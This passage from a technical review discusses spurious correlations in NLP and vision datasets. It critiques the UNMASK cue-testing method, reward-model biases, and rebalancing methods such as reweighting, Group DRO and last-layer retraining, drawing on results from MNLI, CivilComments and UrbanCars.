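Before editing any examples, Ravuru and Srivastava screened the cues on existing examples in which the cue suggests the wrong label. For the negation cue, these are pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions. The negation cue passes if the classifier wrongly answers "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on pairs without a negation. All ten cues passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, so the screen removed none. Four of them later failed the stricter test on RoBERTa, perhaps because pairs with a cue such as negation differ from other pairs in ways that also affect the classifier's answer.

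In the stricter test, GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the cue while preserving the relation between the two sentences. The rule confirmed that the cue was gone. Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without seeing the intended label, and if its answer was different, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again. All the original pairs had the label that the cue predicts, so the correct answer was meant to be the same before and after the edit. The paired shift for example *j* is

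Δ*p*<sub>j</sub> = *p*(*y*<sub>k</sub> | *x*<sub>j</sub><sup>cf</sup>) − *p*(*y*<sub>k</sub> | *x*<sub>j</sub>)

where *x*<sub>j</sub> is the original pair, *x*<sub>j</sub><sup>cf</sup> is the edited copy, and *p*(*y*<sub>k</sub> | ·) is the classifier's probability for the cue's label. If that probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the shift is −15 percentage points.

The researchers call a feature "causally exploited" if the average shift is below −3 points, a paired *t*-test gives a probability under 0.01, and the shift is in the expected direction. (The last condition adds nothing, since an average below −3 points is already in that direction.)

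### Results on MNLI

The table lists the ten cues. The shifts appear to be for BERT, because RoBERTa's shifts were under 3 points for the three cues that only BERT used.

| Cue | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean shift (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
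| Over 40% of all distinct words in common | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in one sentence only | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | yes | no |
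| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | no | no |

BERT relied on nine cues and RoBERTa on six, and these results were the same in all three training runs of each model. RoBERTa still relied on two of the contradiction cues, including the plain negation cue. The three it did not rely on are narrower combinations that overlap with these two. For instance, any pair with "no" or "none" in its second sentence also satisfies the negation rule. So the two models don't necessarily differ in three separate ways.

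Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to show that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the feature. The point is sound, but this row is weak evidence for it. The reported precision and coverage imply that the rule applied to only about six of the 1,500 held-back pairs, five of them contradictions, so the odds ratio of 10.01 is very uncertain. The reliance test used just 27 edited pairs. Its average shift of −7.4 points was larger than the shifts for two cues that passed, but the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so "not shown" would be a fairer verdict than "not used". RoBERTa's result on the "there is" cue is better evidence, because the average shift across 78 pairs was close to zero.

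### Problems with the edits

The test assumes that an edit removes the cue and changes nothing else. According to the second sentence in one published example, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In GPT-4o's version, temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown", although the instructions had forbidden swapping in synonyms. The new sentence is as negative as the original, but the rule counts the negation as removed because neither "cannot" nor "unknown" is on its list. The measured shift therefore reflects reliance on the listed words. A classifier that responded to negation in any form might hardly change its answer, and the test would miss its reliance on negation.

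Edits can also change the correct answer, which biases the test the other way. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 clearly kept their label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. The other five MNLI edits were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely". If the classifier's probability for "contradiction" correctly fell by 60 points on one pair in ten, the average would fall by 6 points without any fault in the classifier. That is nearly as large as the smallest shifts in the table. BERT and RoBERTa received the same edits, so a faulty edit should affect both. RoBERTa's near-zero shift on the "there is" cue therefore suggests that faulty edits didn't cause BERT's shift there. The comparison can't rule out faulty edits as a cause for the cues that both models used.

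Language models also tidy up what they rewrite. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change, so comparing an original with its rewrite mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of the tidying. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. For an answer *y* that has the feature, they compute

δ = *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0))

where *R* is the reward model's score, Re(*y*, 0) is a rewrite without the feature, and the outer Re(·, 1) puts the feature back. Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so the tidying should cancel out on average. They prove that it does if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of the feature. UNMASK compares a single edit with the original. Adding a negation back and comparing the two edited versions would be an inexpensive improvement,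 though adding a negation may have other side effects than removing one.

Pairs often contain several cues, and GPT-4o removes them together by default (four in the temple example), so each cue gets credit for the whole shift. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the shift as an upper bound on each cue's own contribution. This bound holds only if the other cues push the prediction in the same direction. Removing a negation and a word overlap together could shift the prediction less than removing the negation alone, because the two cues point to different labels.

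The test leaves out some cues because nobody can write them as rules. Ravuru and Srivastava mention topic and style, and sarcasm is presumably another such cue.

### Sentiment words and other task features

The statistical filters again selected ten cues for each of two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, with average odds ratios around five. Each cue was a list of words, such as "superb" and "excellent", or "stupid" and "terrible". Five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDB appeared in enough reviews to be tested, and BERT relied on none of them. The average shift was −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB.

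These words are task features, since calling a film superb is a good reason to label the review positive. Ravuru and Srivastava expected the null result for this reason, but they also describe the associations as ones that "models have learned to ignore", which doesn't follow. An edit that removes "superb" has to keep the review positive, so other words must still express the praise, and an IMDB review has 231 words on average. The test shows that BERT doesn't need these particular words when others express the same opinion. A classifier that used nothing but sentiment words could get the same result. BERT evidently does use the information, since its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.07% to 72.22% when the researchers used a method called LEACE to erase the directions for these cues from its internal representation.

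Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a clearer way to think about such cases. They ask how the correct label depends on a feature, using two probabilities:

- probability of necessity: among examples that have the feature and the label, how often the correct label would change if the feature changed
- probability of sufficiency: among examples that have neither, how often adding the feature would produce the label

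The director's name in a film review is low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a good model should give the same answer whatever the name is. Negation in a sentence pair is often necessary for the label but not sufficient. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence about compounding, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. Even a perfect reader relies on negation, but a model that finds one should read the rest of the pair before answering "contradiction".

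Ravuru and Srivastava call both negation and word overlap "logically independent" of the relation between the sentences, while Joshi and colleagues classify both as necessary. Joshi and colleagues' view seems linguistically right to me, but the dispute applies only partly to UNMASK's edits.

Because the edits keep the correct label fixed, a large fall in probability is a fault whether or not negation matters in general.

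The test still can't separate task features from spurious cues. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, removing a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any cue, lowering BERT's probability for "toxic" by 66.8 points. Insults indicate toxicity much as "terrible" indicates a bad review, yet the insults passed the test and the sentiment words failed it. The difference probably depends on how easily a text can stay toxic or positive without the listed words.

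### What the confirmed cues bought

On CivilComments, nine of the ten cues passed for BERT even when each edit targeted a single cue. Six of the ten rules contain words for identity groups, and together they cover all eight groups that human annotators had marked except "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava used the rules to sort the training data into groups automatically, then applied deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a model's last layer on balanced groups. To check whether the search was worthwhile, they repeated the retraining with cues from simpler methods. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

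| Source of the cues | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 58.97 ± 1.32% | 92.59% |
| Single words associated with a label | 64.80 ± 6.91% | 90.44% |
| The same words after UNMASK's statistical filters | 68.19 ± 0.85% | 90.51% |
| A language model's proposals, unfiltered | 65.10 ± 4.21% | 89.71% |
| UNMASK | 71.84 ± 1.94% | 90.99% |

UNMASK's result is close to the 70.1% that earlier researchers reported with hand-labelled groups, but little of the gain comes from testing for reliance. With all ten cues, including the one that failed the test, worst-group accuracy was 70.67%. That is 1.17 points lower, a difference well within the variation between runs. BERT relied on nearly all the cues the filters had selected, so the test had little to remove. The test would have been more useful on IMDB, where it rejected every cue and retraining on those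 cues did not help.

The choice of retraining method matters too. In a product of experts, the classifier trains alongside a simple model that sees only the cues, so learning what the cues already predict does little to reduce the training loss. With this method on CivilComments, UNMASK's cues gave 65.96% worst-group accuracy, against 69.34% for single words. For all eight identity groups, which include Muslims and gay people, the classifier trained with UNMASK's cues wrongly flagged fewer non-toxic comments than the simpler methods did on average, but it missed more toxic ones, with accuracy on toxic comments up to 5.86 points lower.

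For MNLI, the researchers tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap is misleading. A weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, from 52.41% to 64.99%, and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by about a point. RoBERTa gained 4.08 points on HANS from a much higher starting accuracy. BERT still got most of the hardest of the three kinds of misleading pair wrong, with accuracy rising only from about 1% to 19%. The comparison with simpler methods is also weaker here, because the researchers ran those only once and UNMASK's results varied widely between runs.

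A model's HANS score depends on more than its reliance on word overlap. Joshi and colleagues tested a larger version of RoBERTa on pairs with high overlap where the second sentence does not follow from the first. It classified 93.6% of these pairs correctly when they came from MNLI, but only 56.2% when they came from HANS. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", and a model may fail on those for reasons other than overlap.

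### Preference data and larger models

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first half of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models that marks some answers to each prompt as chosen and others as rejected. These are some of the cues it found.

| Subset | Cue | Answer is more often | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase, when the prompt concerns personal information | Chosen | 161 |
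| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |

In a sixth subset, on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed. The researchers say that the method recovers known biases of reward models, but they tested no reward model, so its findings are correlations in the benchmark. Some of these correlations run opposite to those biases. For example, other researchers have found that reward models favour long answers, but a model with that preference would lose points on the Focus subset. The largest odds ratio may not indicate a fault, because refusing to reveal personal information is often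 the right answer.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They made the pairs with the double rewrite from Reber and colleagues, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. The features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's. The models' training data were only slightly skewed towards jargon. When just one of two answers contained it, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, so a model can rely strongly on a feature that is only weakly correlated with annotators' choices in its training data.

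The approach also works on models much larger than BERT. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model read 30 inputs and proposed concepts to test. For each concept, it then wrote two versions of each test input, one that strengthened the concept and one that weakened it. The researchers counted the pairs that received different decisions and used McNemar's test to check whether more of them went one way than chance would explain. They divided the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of concepts to correct for multiple tests. Because both versions are edited, some side effects of the rewriting should cancel out.

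The effects were small. In hiring they ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants with a minority religion. For a third of the reported biases, the 95% interval around the effect included zero, so some may not be real. The list is also incomplete because Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for influences that the models' explanations leave out, so they dropped any concept that a model cited in more than 30% of the relevant explanations, even if the model relied on it heavily.

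### Who decides that a feature is spurious

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only for a systematic shift in decisions, and leave the question of whether the shift is inappropriate to a later audit. UNMASK has no such audit. It makes that judgement at the start, by prompting GPT-4o for patterns that are not essential to the task. GPT-4o's answers included "excellent" for film reviews and "idiot" for toxic comments. A person reading the ten rules for each dataset could have struck these out in a few minutes.

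Researchers disagree about what grounds that person should use for the decision. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) disputes the view that every simple correlation between an input feature and a label is spurious in language tasks, and contrasts it with a causal view, on which a correlation is spurious if it has no direct causal explanation. Bell and Wang extended their count to 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 4%. Of the four objections they had identified, failure to generalise was the most common, at 44%, and irrelevance to the task was second, at 36%.

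Different grounds for judging a feature often lead to the same verdict but different remedies. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia classifier that responded to a metal token, which technicians place on the patient before an X-ray and whose position varies slightly between hospitals. A curator who objects that the token is irrelevant might mask it in every image. A curator who worries about generalisation might instead collect scans from more hospitals, and would have to specify which ones, which papers rarely do.

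Sometimes the verdicts also differ. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested strongly preferred answers formatted as lists. People did too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs of answers. The preference is therefore human-like, but list formatting may still be irrelevant to whether an answer is good. Whether a feature is relevant can also depend on the available labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show a person holding the catch, and the person counts as background because ImageNet has no label for "angler".

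Bell and Wang cite a proposal that people with differing interests, including a model's users, should help define the tests it must pass. The retrained toxicity classifier shows why this could matter. Someone whose harmless comments a filter keeps deleting would probably welcome the change, but someone who receives abuse that the filter now misses would not, and both may belong to the same identity group.

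## Rebalancing the examples already collected

Once someone has judged a feature to be a spurious cue, the cheapest remedy is to keep the existing examples and change how much each one counts in training. The aim is to make the label independent of the cue, so that for every label and every value of the cue

P(label | cue) = P(label)

Under this condition, 38% of the big follicles would be growing, the same share as in the whole dataset, instead of 75%. Size alone would then not help a model guess the stage.

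### Weighting and deleting examples

Write *n*<sub>y</sub> for the number of examples with label *y*, *n*<sub>a</sub> for the number with cue value *a*, and *n*<sub>ya</sub> for the number with both. If label and cue were independent, the group would contain *N* · (*n*<sub>y</sub> / *N*) · (*n*<sub>a</sub> / *N*) = *n*<sub>y</sub>*n*<sub>a</sub> / *N* examples. The weight of each example is this expected count divided by the actual one:

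*w*<sub>ya</sub> = *n*<sub>y</sub>*n*<sub>a</sub> / (*N* · *n*<sub>ya</sub>)

For the big primordial follicles, the expected count is 931 × 614 / 1,507 ≈ 379. There are only 155 of them, so each gets a weight of 2.45.

| Group | Actual count | Expected count | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small primordial | 776 | 552 | 0.71 |
| Big primordial | 155 | 379 | 2.45 |
| Small growing | 117 | 341 | 2.92 |
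| Big growing | 459 | 235 | 0.51 |

During training, the algorithm multiplies the loss on each image by its weight. The weighted totals for each stage and each size are the same as before, but the rule that calls every big follicle "growing" now gets (552 + 235) / 1,507 = 52% of the weighted images right, down from 82%. Always answering "primordial" would get 62% right.

Reweighting increases variance. The two rare groups make up 18% of the images but now carry 48% of the weight, so the result depends heavily on 272 photographs and on any mistakes in their labels. A standard formula from survey statistics, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², gives an effective sample size of about 932 images instead of 1,507. The cutoff between "small" and "big" also matters more, because many of the follicles are close to it, and a primordial follicle just below it has a weight of 0.71 while one just above it has a weight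 of 2.45.

Weighting examples also has less effect on a network that memorises them. Once the network has memorised an image, its loss on that image is close to zero, so multiplying the loss by three changes little.

Equal subsampling avoids weights by deleting images at random until every group is as small as the smallest. For the follicles, this keeps 4 × 117 = 468 images, or 31%, and discards 659 of the 776 small primordial follicles. Independence doesn't require equal groups. A curator could instead cut only the big growing follicles, from 459 to 23. That would leave 1,071 images with an odds ratio of almost exactly 1, but the model would have only 23 examples of a kind of follicle that is common in practice.

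Both approaches fail if a group is empty. The weight formula divides by zero, and subsampling to the size of the smallest group deletes the whole dataset. If the dataset had no images of large primordial follicles, for example, someone would have to find or generate some.

### Training methods that use groups

Fixed weights remove the correlation, but they don't guarantee that the model does well on every group. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) targets this directly by minimising the largest group loss, max<sub>g</sub> *L*<sub>g</sub>, instead of the average group loss. During training, it keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss. Nguyen (2022) notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. It can also overfit small groups, so it needs strong regularisation,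 which limits how closely the network can fit the training data.

*Just Train Twice* (2021) replaces these labels with a first model's mistakes. Researchers train a model in the ordinary way, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model that gives those examples more weight. If the first model behaved like the size rule, its mistakes would be exactly the 155 big primordial and 117 small growing follicles. If it had memorised its training set, there would be no mistakes to collect, so it must not fit the data too closely. The method still uses group labels on a smaller validation set to choose its settings.

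Deep feature reweighting, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), is based on the finding that an ordinarily trained network learns features of both the object and the background, so the problem is mainly how the last layer combines them. Researchers train the network on all the data, freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on a small set in which all groups are equally large. This wastes less data than deleting examples. For the follicles, the small set could be the 468 subsampled images, and the other 1,039 would still help train the earlier layers.

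Retraining only the last layer can't recover a feature that the network has lost before that layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that this loss sometimes happens and that retraining on features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, retrained networks on images edited to randomise the cues. The results suggest that pretraining affects how well last-layer retraining works. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer gave 95.7% worst-group accuracy on photographs of birds, against 98.2% for retraining the whole network. In a network trained from scratch to distinguish cats from dogs, the figures were 19.0% and 71.3%.

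Alavi also ran the three older methods on several benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 92.2% |
| Portraits, by hair colour | 44.8% | 87.6% | 49.8% | 89.9% |
| *Spawrious*, one-to-one version | 55.1% | 80.1% | 53.7% | 71.9% |
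| *Spawrious*, many-to-many version | 34.1% | 40.2% | 26.6% | 44.1% |

The methods with more group information did better. Alavi used the same optimiser for every method, which may have put Just Train Twice at a disadvantage because that method depends on how the first model was trained.

All three methods did badly when some groups had almost no examples. Alavi added four cues to the pictures of cats and dogs, and each cue matched the label 95% of the time. The expected number of training images, out of 8,000, with all four cues pointing to the wrong animal is 8,000 × 0.05⁴ = 0.05, so there were probably none. Worst-group accuracy was 0.2% for Just Train Twice, 34.4% for Group DRO and 43.6% for deep feature reweighting, compared with 70.9% for training on images edited to randomise all four cues.

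A toxicologist can group follicles by measuring them, but most datasets have no labels for their cues. Explanations can supply these labels. The activations of a neuron that people have labelled "water" can rank photographs by how much water they show, and *ExMap* (2024) uses heatmaps in place of group labels. UNMASK's rules sort text into groups automatically. Ten rules and three labels give 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 possible combinations, many of which would contain few or no examples. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore balance the six groups for each rule separately and then pool the selected examples. The pooled set may still be unbalanced for any one rule, because examples chosen to balance negation may be skewed in word overlap.

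### How many features to balance

A curator can impose the independence condition on one cue or on every feature in the dataset. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in language understanding no single feature should carry information about the label. In their example, the word "amazing" usually occurs in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning and so judges the whole text. A model that learns "amazing means positive" has learned how reviewers tend to use the word, and it can label a review while ignoring the rest of the text.

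They also explain why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose the people who build a dataset discard a share *r* of the negative examples that contain "amazing". If the word was evenly split before, the share of positive examples among those that remain is 1 / (2 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5, it is two thirds, in a dataset of any size. To detect such skews, Gardner and colleagues compute

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *n*)

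where *n* is the number of times a word occurs, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share under an even split. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI, they found far more skewed words than earlier researchers had, including "for", "to" and "near".

This test measures how certain a skew is, not how large it is. After the researchers' correction for testing 28,000 words, a word with a 35% share instead of 33.3% would fail the test once it had occurred about 20,000 times. To see whether skewed words affect models, they gave classifiers sentence pairs consisting of a single word. On SNLI, the 50 most skewed words for each label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 least skewed. But they acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a real sentence, so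 this is weak evidence that models rely on skewed words.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words doesn't go far enough, and that extending the balancing would go too far. They illustrate the first problem with four training examples: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorise the pairs, and will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". If single words are spurious because context can reverse their meaning, then pairs are spurious for the same reason.

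But balancing word pairs as well would require a negative example of "very good" for every positive one, which would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky extend this argument to combinations of any length. If a dataset balances every combination of words up to the length of its longest document, no model can learn the task from it.

Their argument rules out removing every correlation, but it is a much weaker objection to removing a few chosen ones. In the follicle images, balancing the number of cell layers against the stage would make the task impossible, but nobody would propose it, because the layers define the stage. The four-example dataset even supports limited balancing, because a model can learn from it what "not" does, although "not" has no correlation with the label. A curator can therefore balance negation without preventing a model from using it properly.

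Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection is that correlations contain useful knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. Similarly, going by this dataset, a big follicle has a 75% chance of being a growing one if its cells are too blurred to count. A model trained on the weighted images would put the chance at 38%. The 75% estimate is better for routine counts, but not for testing a chemical that might make follicles swell.

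Whether to balance the data depends on what the model is for, and the two papers' positions on this are closer than they appear. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word "amazing" helps a model classify reviews accurately, and object only if the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and improves generalisation. They also make an exception for social biases, such as links between professions and gender, where a model should have no default assumption.

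Neither paper tests what a model gains or loses from training on fully balanced data. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that earlier researchers had found to improve generalisation. It had far fewer skewed words than a random subset of the same size, which supports their view, though the subset may differ in other ways. Schwartz and Stanovsky point to datasets built by filtering out easy examples, such as HellaSWAG, where accuracy rose from 47% to 93% within about two years as models grew. They take this as a sign that larger models find subtler correlations, but larger models may also simply be better at the task.

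*Informativeness and Invariance* offers a more practical criterion. It treats a correlation between a feature and a label as most troubling when changing the feature would not change the correct label, because such correlations often fail in new domains. By that standard, a curator of film reviews should balance positive and negative labels among reviews that mention "Spielberg", but not among those that contain "amazing", because changing that word can change the correct label.

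### Balancing one cue and leaving another

Real datasets usually contain several cues, and a curator may know about only one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this case in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car in 95% of images. The two match independently, so both match in 90.25% of images, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

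The researchers trained a ResNet-50 with group labels for one cue or for both. The first column of numbers gives accuracy weighted by the group sizes in the training data. The other columns give the percentage-point difference between that accuracy and the accuracy on test images where the named cue does not match the car.

| Method | Cue labels used | Accuracy | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
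|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Equal subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Equal subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
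| Deep feature reweighting | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Equal subsampling | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

In all six runs with labels for one cue, the gap for that cue shrank and the gap for the other cue grew. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up.

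Labels for both cues helped with both, but equal subsampling over all eight groups lowered accuracy to 71.1% because it kept so few images. UrbanCars has 4,000 training images per class, according to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), so each of the two smallest groups has about ten, and subsampling keeps only about 80 of the 8,000 images. Deep feature reweighting had trouble with images where both cues were mismatched, probably for the same reason. In Alavi's later experiments it reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, perhaps because Alavi retrained the last layer on validation data, where the groups are larger.

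Just Train Twice uses no cue labels in training, and which cue it made the model rely on less depended on how long the first model trained. After one pass through the data, the first model's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%, so its mistakes were mostly on images with a mismatched background. The second model then had a smaller gap for the background (−8.1) but a larger one for the object (−13.3). After two passes, the first model followed both cues about equally, and the second model's gaps were −23.3 for the background and −5.3 for the object.

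Li and colleagues describe these results as increased reliance on the other cue. Equal subsampling makes that likely because balancing the background alone leaves 800 images and cuts the number with a mismatched object from 400 to 40. The network then has far fewer examples that count against relying on the object.

But a gap can grow without any increase in reliance. Alavi analyses a simplified linear model in which each feature has a strength of ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)). Here ρ is the share of training examples in which the feature points to the correct label. The model adds the strengths of the features that point to the correct label, subtracts the strengths of those that point to the wrong one, and is right if the total is positive. A cue that points to the correct label in 95% of training examples has a strength of about 2.9. Suppose the car itself has a strength of 2.

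- A truck on a forest road beside a fire hydrant scores 2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2, and the model is right.
- After someone balances the background, its strength is zero. The same truck scores 2 − 2.9 = −0.9, and the model is wrong.
- A truck in an alley beside a fire hydrant scores 2 − 2.9 − 2.9 = −3.8 before balancing and −0.9 afterwards.

The model relies on the object exactly as much as before. The background had been offsetting the misleading hydrant, and balancing removed that effect. In this linear model, balancing another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, because accuracy on images where both cues were mismatched improved in all six runs that used labels for one cue.

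Alavi tested the prediction by editing images to randomise chosen cues, which removes their correlation with the label as rebalancing would. On photographs of birds with a misleading background and a misleading watermark, randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. In the experiment with four cues, 95% of the significant falls in accuracy occurred in groups where the newly randomised cue had pointed to the right answer, as the theory predicts. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Alavi used AI tools to help formulate and prove the theorems, but the experiments support the main prediction independently of the proofs.

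The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and that adding a similar watermark to test images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After training meant to reduce reliance on texture, the increase was 36 points. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the six-point difference is three pictures.

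*MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, describes the effects of interactions between cues as unknown.

### Retesting after rebalancing

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual evaluation confirms only that a model avoids the known shortcuts, even though removing those can lead the model to exploit others. A curator who has balanced one cue should therefore test the retrained model for every candidate cue on the original list, including those the old model ignored.

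Weights that remove one correlation can strengthen another. For example, if most of the big primordial follicles came from one microscope, giving them a weight of 2.45 would also strengthen the link between that microscope and the label "primordial". A table of weighted counts for each remaining candidate would show this before training a model.

Worst-group accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate a model after training. On UrbanCars, Group DRO with background labels improved accuracy on images where both the background and the co-occurring object were mismatched, but accuracy fell from about 86% to 69% where only the object was mismatched. Group accuracies can't show whether the model had come to rely more on the object or had lost the background's help. To separate these two explanations, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares each UrbanCars image with edited copies that change only the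 background, remove only the object, or do both, while leaving the car unchanged.

The measurement should be the change in the model's score or probability, because a count of changed answers can miss cues that duplicate one another. When Alavi planted eight cues in the pictures of cats and dogs, randomising any one of them rarely changed the answer, because the other seven were enough to keep it the same. A test that counted changed answers found no cues in three of five runs, while one based on the change in score found all eight.

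## Creating new examples that break a cue

If a dataset has too few images of big primordial follicles to rebalance it, you can find more or make them by editing other images. An editor could remove the extra layer of cells from a big growing follicle, which changes the correct label to "primordial", or enlarge a small primordial follicle, which leaves the label unchanged. She has to know what defines the label to make the first edit, and what the cue is to make the second.

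### Editing text by hand

In the best-known early experiment, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to edit film reviews so that the label changed from negative to positive or from positive to negative. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker turned the "worst" scene in a sports film into the "wildest" and raised the rating from three stars to eight.

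The workers didn't need to know what the cues were. The word "horror", for example, is more common in negative reviews, but a worker can make a review positive without deleting it, so it usually stays in both versions. It then occurs about equally often with each label in the combined dataset and no longer helps a model predict the label. The same is true of every other word the workers leave alone, including cues nobody has thought of.

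The table shows accuracy for a linear classifier that uses only word frequencies and for BERT.

| Training data | Linear, original reviews | Linear, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

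The linear classifier trained on original reviews had close to chance accuracy on edited ones, so it had relied heavily on words that the editors considered irrelevant. BERT's accuracy fell much less. Replacing half the originals with edited versions lowered both models' accuracy on ordinary reviews by between one and two points.

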